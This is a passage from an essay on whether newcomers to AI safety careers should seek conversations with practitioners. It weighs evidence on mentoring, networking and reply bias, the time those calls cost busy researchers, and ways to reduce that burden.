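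Referrals did not explain these gains, even though 61% of comparable skilled workers had found their first job through friends or family. Alfonsi and colleagues analysed recordings of the conversations and compared students who had been lucky or unlucky in their mentor. The best mentors provided encouragement and information about entry-level jobs. Half of the mentored students also received about $12 towards their job search, and that half spent more of their calls on search tips and gained less after a year than the other half. The engineer might likewise learn more by asking Dana about the first two years of the job than by asking how to word a CV.

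Training people to network has had less impressive results. *Can job seekers achieve more through networking?* (Wanberg, van Hooft and colleagues, 2020) studied 491 unemployed people in Minnesota. Some took an online course that lasted about 77 minutes on average and taught them to ask contacts for advice and information rather than a job. Six months later, 66% of those who took the course had found work, compared with 65% and 72% in two control groups.

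The course did make people more confident about networking. Those who found work also rated their new jobs slightly better relative to their old ones, at 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.30 and 0.35 in the control groups. Wanberg and colleagues attribute the better jobs to the extra confidence, but that explanation is less certain because they randomised the course, not confidence. They also counted only people who finished the course, who may have been unusually diligent. The result also doesn't show that conversations are useless for finding work, because the course increased networking only slightly and local unemployment was just 3.8%, so most people could find a job without much help.

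LinkedIn tested the value of contacts on a far larger scale in experiments between 2015 and 2019, randomly varying the new connections it recommended to more than 20 million members. Some members formed more weak ties, meaning connections with whom they shared few contacts or exchanged few messages. Weaker ties led to more job moves than the strongest ones. The most useful connections shared some contacts with the member, but the benefit fell beyond about ten shared contacts.

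A practitioner who answers a cold message is also a weak tie, so the LinkedIn result is encouraging for newcomers. But the experiments counted a job move whenever someone joined a company where a connection already worked, subject to timing rules. They can't show whether the connection recommended the person or just made them aware of the company. The chance of a move through any single tie was well under 1%.

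How much of this applies to AI safety depends on what is holding newcomers back. The Ugandan students were turning down jobs that could have led to better ones. Most people trying to enter AI safety have few offers to turn down, and many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so lower expectations won't be enough. They could still help someone who overlooks a stepping-stone job. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty for someone entering AI policy. If the engineer thinks a junior job in Congress is beneath her, Dana might persuade her otherwise.

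The LinkedIn result probably applies best to complete outsiders, who share few or no contacts with the practitioners they meet. In a small field, someone who already knows 20 practitioners will share many contacts with the next one and may hear little that is new.

A small field also makes it harder to tell whether conversations do any good overall. The mentored students were a tiny fraction of Uganda's job seekers, so they are unlikely to have taken many jobs from the control group. But when an AI safety organisation has one vacancy, the engineer's success means somebody else misses out. The field gains only if she does the job better than that person would have, or if the post would otherwise have stayed empty.

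### Whether learning the requirements rewards conformity

If practitioners teach newcomers what employers want to hear, employers may end up hiring the people who are best at repeating it. This worry came up in the 2026 interviews on generalist roles. Candidates may know the field's vocabulary but have little else to offer, and committed outsiders can seem indifferent because they don't know it. One critic argues that employers also favour left-leaning politics and atheism, which have nothing to do with AI safety. Another professional, aged 50, found people open to different views.

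Organisations' work suffers when they hire people like their existing staff. One interviewee described operations teams whose staff had no background in operations and whose work needed correcting. Informational interviews would make this problem worse if they only helped more applicants imitate insiders.

The reply is that insiders learn the requirements from their friends anyway, so keeping the requirements from outsiders only protects the insiders' advantage. This is convincing when the requirement is relevant to the job. If the engineer learns that a think tank expects a policy brief, she can write one, and the employer can judge her on it. The reply is less convincing when the requirement only shows that someone belongs to the group, since learning to say "takeoff speed" may get her past a careless interviewer without giving the employer any evidence about her work.

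The reply also assumes that outsiders can get the conversations. People who live near London or Washington, or who find it easy to approach strangers, will get more of them. Employers could reach everyone else by publishing what they look for, and practitioners who keep giving callers the same answer could write it down. The field-builder's list of context is long, but it at least lets someone in Ohio read what a well-connected applicant would learn in conversation.

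The engineer can learn what an employer wants without agreeing with it. The field-builder warns applicants against pretending to be more or less worried about AI than they are, because they wouldn't do well in an organisation where they couldn't be honest. If a practitioner says the whole team expects AI to transform the world within five years, and the engineer doubts it, she can ask how the team treats people who disagree before deciding whether to apply.

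## What the conversations cost the people who are asked

The engineer calculated that spending ten hours talking to practitioners before a three-month fellowship would gain her a net six hours, but she counted only her own time. If the practitioners also gave up ten hours, the two sides together would lose four. With 1,000 hours at stake, her net gain was 36 hours, and the combined gain would still be 26. Even that gain assumes that an hour of a practitioner's time is worth no more than an hour of hers.

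Someone who thinks newcomers ask for too many of these conversations could argue as follows:

1. Experienced practitioners are scarce, and the field needs their time for other work.
2. Advising every newcomer to hold several conversations sends many requests to the same few people.
3. Most of the conversations cover the same ground.
4. So a conversation can help a newcomer and still cost the field more than it gains.

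### Whether the burden is real

The first premise has good support. The people MATS Research interviewed said that a shortage of senior staff who can supervise others holds technical organisations back even when they have money. Each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before supervision gets worse. AI may be making the shortage worse, because junior engineers often miss design flaws in a coding agent's work that experienced engineers notice. In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, Brundage (2024) describes a similar impression of AI policy research from his time at OpenAI, with too few senior people who could mentor others and many juniors competing for each job.

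But supervising someone takes months, while a call takes half an hour, and a researcher who turns down a call doesn't necessarily spend that time supervising. The shortage is a good reason to protect a few people's working hours, but a weaker reason to discourage calls in general.

Whether the second premise holds depends on whom newcomers write to. If each of the roughly 1,500 people 80,000 Hours advises in a year then had the four half-hour conversations its guide recommends, practitioners would spend 3,000 hours on them, about a year and a half of one person's work. If the calls were spread evenly over 600 practitioners, each would have ten a year. If everyone wrote to the same 20 people, each would have about six a week.

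Newcomers tend to write to the same people. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a common mistake is to contact the most prominent person in an area, who gets the most emails and is the least likely to reply.

As for the third premise, Brundage gave career advice several times a week and noticed some questions recurring. Nanda has told so many people who wanted mentoring to apply to MATS that he thinks he should put the answer on his website. Other questions, such as what is wrong with the engineer's memo, need a new answer each time.

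The conclusion also leaves out what the field gains when practitioners find talented people. One person who does many introductory calls expected the calls to be useful mostly for the advice, but later decided that perhaps most of their value came from working out what each caller was good at and connecting the promising ones with someone who could help them more.

### Anschell's case for answering

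Sam Anschell's *Strangers calling* gives the strongest defence of taking these calls. Anschell, who describes having a junior role, reports about 550 calls and meetings over three years, plus brief written exchanges with about 1,000 people. Anschell reasons that if one 15-minute call in 1,000 leads someone into a high-impact career they would not otherwise have had, each such career takes 15,000 minutes of calls, or about six working weeks.

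The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption. None of Anschell's 550 calls appeared to be a significant catalyst for a career change. When something happens zero times in *n* independent tries, the highest rate reasonably consistent with that record is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 550 calls, that is about one in 183. The chance of seeing no successes in 550 calls would be 58% if the true rate were one in 1,000, and 95% if it were one in 10,000. Anschell's experience is therefore compatible with the assumption but doesn't support it.

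Anschell may also have missed some successes, since only about 10% of people followed up with news or further questions. If people whose careers changed were no more likely to write than the others, Anschell would have heard from only about 55 of the 550 callers, and the upper limit would rise to about one in 18. Some effects are also too small for one adviser to notice. In the Ugandan experiment, for example, no mentor could have detected the average rise in earnings by following a handful of students.

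Anschell also offers a version of the estimate in which a call has a 1% chance of earning 10% of the credit for a career. The expected benefit is the same. This version is much harder to check, but it fits the record better, because a call that earned a tenth of the credit wouldn't look like a significant catalyst.

The other results are modest. After Anschell began sending people a link to an online effective altruism community, about 15% joined. About 40% said they felt more motivated to keep applying for high-impact jobs, though Anschell admits they may have said so out of politeness. Many of the messages came from people who had lost jobs at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, or at organisations it funded, so the results may not apply to AI safety.

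The time spent per career also depends on the length of a call. A typical call probably takes closer to 45 minutes than 15, with half an hour of talking and 15 minutes of scheduling and follow-up. The table shows the time in 40-hour weeks.

| Calls needed for one extra career | At 15 minutes each | At 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 10,000 | 63 weeks | 188 weeks |

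A 40-year career contains roughly 1,900 working weeks, so even 188 weeks of calls per career would be well worthwhile if nobody else would have done the work. But the field usually gains only the difference between the newcomer and whoever would otherwise have got the job. Suppose that difference is worth 5% of a career, or about 95 weeks. The calls are then still worthwhile at 19 weeks per career, but not at 188. If the practitioner is a senior researcher whose time is worth ten times the newcomer's, the 19 weeks count as 190, and the calls are not worthwhile at one success in 1,000.

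Anschell makes a similar exception for people like the philosopher Peter Singer, who shouldn't post a link for booking calls because he can do more good by writing and speaking. Managers may also need to protect their time. The case for taking calls is strongest for junior practitioners, who have more time and are often better placed to describe how to get into the field.

### Whether asking is an imposition

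Some advisers think a request isn't a burden, because nobody has to accept it. Zershaaneh tells readers, "You're not imposing just by reaching out", because the recipient decides whether the conversation is worth their time. Nanda and Jones say most busy people can easily read and decline a well-written message, and that it sometimes comes from someone they want to meet.

Others find declining harder. In *Advice for interacting with busy people*, Severin (2023) describes going from plenty of time to an overflowing inbox. Better-connected people get more requests and have to refuse more often, and many of them dislike letting others down. Severin suggests that senders write something like "no worries if not" and respond warmly to a refusal. Anschell accepts that some people find talking to strangers draining and suggests keeping a polite refusal ready to paste.

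One commenter on Severin's post thought it would discourage the wrong people, because newcomers already hold back out of a feeling that they are unimportant. The commenter also thought that for every person who gets too much mentoring, there are probably a dozen who get too little. The commenter and another graduate student once spent about an hour and a half on an email proposing a project to a famous professor, who turned them down in a line that probably took 15 seconds to write.

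Both sides can be right about different people. Severin describes being unusually willing to ask for favours and wrote the advice for people who are the same way. Someone who has spent a week wondering whether to send one email needs the opposite advice.

Practitioners find a request harder to decline when a friend emails them with the newcomer copied in than when a stranger writes, and some resent getting such an introduction without warning. The easiest route for the newcomer can therefore be the most awkward for the practitioner. The friend can avoid this by asking the practitioner privately first.

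Asking for less time doesn't always save time either. A student who replied to Severin had needed about 15 minutes with a busy supervisor but asked for only one. One minute didn't solve the problem, so the student had to come back and took more of the supervisor's time overall.

### The dispute over one-on-ones

Conferences concentrate the demand into a weekend. calebp, a forum user who had just enjoyed EA Global in New York in 2025, complained that friends commonly had 10–15 half-hour one-on-ones a day, compared with up to five at other conferences. Fifteen would take seven and a half hours. calebp would prefer about five a day, with half arranged after the conference starts, so that people would be less tired, could use what they learned in one conversation to choose the next, and would have time for small groups.

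The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global, has survey evidence for its emphasis on one-on-ones, which attendees rate among the most valuable parts of the event. A member of the EA Global team, replying in a personal capacity, said that about a quarter of the team's time still goes on talks, workshops and meetups. They worried that blocking out times when nobody could book one-on-ones would upset some attendees, but conceded that the team doesn't explicitly track the effects of group conversations. It is therefore impossible to tell from the surveys whether a different mix would be better.

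According to one commenter, the organisers of EAGx Prague in 2022 turned off meeting bookings for part of the event and provided plenty of space for groups, and this small obstacle was enough to stop people filling every slot. Another attendee had only seven one-on-ones at the New York conference and found it more relaxing, but met fewer people and learned less that they could act on. They thought they would have been lost without booked meetings at their first EA Global. Newcomers probably gain most from the format, while the practitioners they want to meet carry more of the burden.

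Tired practitioners also give worse conversations. In *Avoiding some 1:1 Pitfalls at EA Global/x*, a member of the conferences' community health team describes a slight rise in complaints about one-on-ones that left people feeling unwelcome or disrespected. Such meetings were a small minority, and the rise didn't seem to continue at the next conference. One attendee met a mentor who was condescending and used her phone while the attendee talked. The staff member thinks ten meetings with a slightly tired practitioner are better than six with an alert one, but that six may be better if the practitioner would be harsh in the extra four.

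Complaints tend to come towards the end of a conference, so newcomers should book an early slot if they can. Practitioners can help by declining requests promptly. One attendee sent at least a dozen requests that nobody accepted or declined, and each pending request blocks a slot that the sender could offer to someone else.

### Who gets a reply

Leaving practitioners to decide whom to help protects their time, but they may not decide fairly. In the best-known test of this, reported in *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities, posing as prospective doctoral students who wanted to discuss research opportunities. Each professor got one message, asking for a ten-minute meeting either that day or the following Monday. Apart from the meeting day, the messages differed only in the student's name, which signalled gender and one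 of five ethnic groups.

Overall, 67% of the professors replied within a week. The results differed according to when the student wanted to meet.

| | White men | Women and ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Replied, meeting today | 69% | 67% |
| Replied, meeting next week | 74% | 64% |
| Agreed to meet today | 36% | 37% |
| Agreed to meet next week | 48% | 38% |

To get four meetings for the following week, a white man would need to write to about eight professors, and anyone else to ten or eleven. Asking to meet the same day would remove the gap, but only because white men would get fewer meetings, while everyone else would get about as many either way.

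In engineering and computer science, the gap in replies to next-week requests was about 11 percentage points. In business it was about 25, and in fine arts it was reversed. Milkman and colleagues found that the gap was no smaller in disciplines with more women and minorities on the faculty. Nearly all the professors who replied offered some help, and the bias was in who got no reply. This bias is hard for an individual to detect, because someone who gets no reply can't tell why.

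A newer experiment, *LinkedOut?* (Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill, 2024), found a similar pattern. The researchers created more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles of young men and used AI-generated photographs to vary only their race. About 20,000 users each got a connection request from a Black profile and a white one with an equivalent CV. They accepted 23% of the requests from Black profiles and 26% of those from white profiles. The researchers then swapped half of the photographs, so that Black and white profiles had comparable networks, and asked the new connections for career advice. Black and white profiles got replies at the same rate, and the advice was equally useful.

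Neither experiment involved AI safety, where reply rates may be very different. Professors have a reason to answer prospective doctoral students. By contrast, a researcher who emailed people from two leading machine learning conferences, offering to pay them for an interview, recalled that usually fewer than 5% responded. One beginner who wanted to work on reducing extreme suffering told Anschell that about 90% of people in effective altruism seemed too busy to talk to beginners, and that most of the time the only one to talk to was ChatGPT.

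The experiments also don't show what happens when AI writes the messages. A tailored email that once took an hour now takes a minute, so practitioners can expect more of them. Nanda looks for good questions about his research as a sign of competence, but anyone can get those from a language model. Practitioners may come to rely more on work they can inspect, such as the engineer's memo, or on mutual acquaintances. Relying on mutual acquaintances would shut out people whose only option is a cold message.

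In the experiment with professors, 95% of replies came within 48 hours, so a newcomer who has heard nothing after a few days can send their one reminder and write to the next person.

### Ways to reduce the burden

| Remedy | What it saves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers to common questions | Repeated explanations | Candour, and accuracy as jobs change |
| Asking people one or two career steps ahead | Senior practitioners' time | A senior view of who succeeds |
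| Lists of practitioners who volunteer for calls | Requests to people who would refuse | The views of people who don't volunteer |
| Office hours and group talks | Hours, because one answer reaches many people | Privacy and attention to each newcomer |
| Advisers who screen introductions | Time spent sorting requests | Opportunities for people the adviser misjudges |
| Asking an AI model first | Basic questions | First-hand experience |

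Written answers save the most time for the least effort. Brundage published his answers partly to reach more people and partly to focus his remaining conversations. Anschell puts a booking link at the end of posts about the job so that people who book a call have already read the basics. Vinitsky, a researcher, wrote a guide to cold emails and expects to answer generic ones with a link to it. But written advice dates quickly, and Brundage called his previous careers document basically obsolete. Practitioners are also less likely to publish complaints about their managers than to mention them on a call.

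Asking less senior people spreads the conversations over more practitioners, which helps even if newcomers ask for just as many. Nanda encourages anyone thinking of emailing him to email someone else, such as a paper's first author, who usually did most of the work, or someone who joined his team in the past six months. Less senior people may be just as useful for technical questions or advice on getting started. They know less about how employers compare candidates, so newcomers with hiring questions may still need someone more senior.

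An organiser at EA UK, a national effective altruism group, has set up a list of volunteers from AI safety and similar organisations. Volunteers fill in a three-minute form saying how many calls they will take and from what kinds of people, so no one has to refuse a stranger or guess who is willing to talk. The list might also reduce unequal treatment if the organiser assigned calls in turn, though letting volunteers choose what kinds of people they speak to could bring some of it back. The main drawback is that volunteers are probably more sociable and enthusiastic about their work than their colleagues, so newcomers should still look for someone who quit.

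A one-hour group session can give ten newcomers answers that would take five hours in separate half-hour calls. EA Global's app already allows up to 24 people in one meeting. Groups suit questions with the same answer for everyone, such as how a fellowship selects people, but they work poorly for personal questions such as "Which of those things would you doubt in me?"

When advisers screen newcomers, practitioners don't have to judge strangers on a paragraph of text. Screening also gives a few advisers a lot of influence over who meets whom, so it works best when newcomers can still write to practitioners directly. One of Severin's commenters suggested that busy people charge for their time instead, and knew someone who had paid a few hundred dollars for an hour with the creator of a successful app. Severin replied that the people with the most potential aren't necessarily those with spare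 cash, so charging everyone would prevent some of the most valuable conversations.

Asking an AI model first takes none of a practitioner's time. Nanda said in 2025 that anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake, and the models have improved greatly since. He suggests giving the model a plan and asking what is missing. Because models tend to flatter users, he tells them the work belongs to a friend who wants brutally honest criticism. The engineer could improve her memo this way before asking Dana to mark it. She can't learn from a model how much Dana enjoyed last week, so she should save the call for questions like that.

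She could also ask Dana's permission to publish her notes, with anything sensitive removed. The next person considering the same move could then start from Dana's answers, even if Dana never had time to reply.
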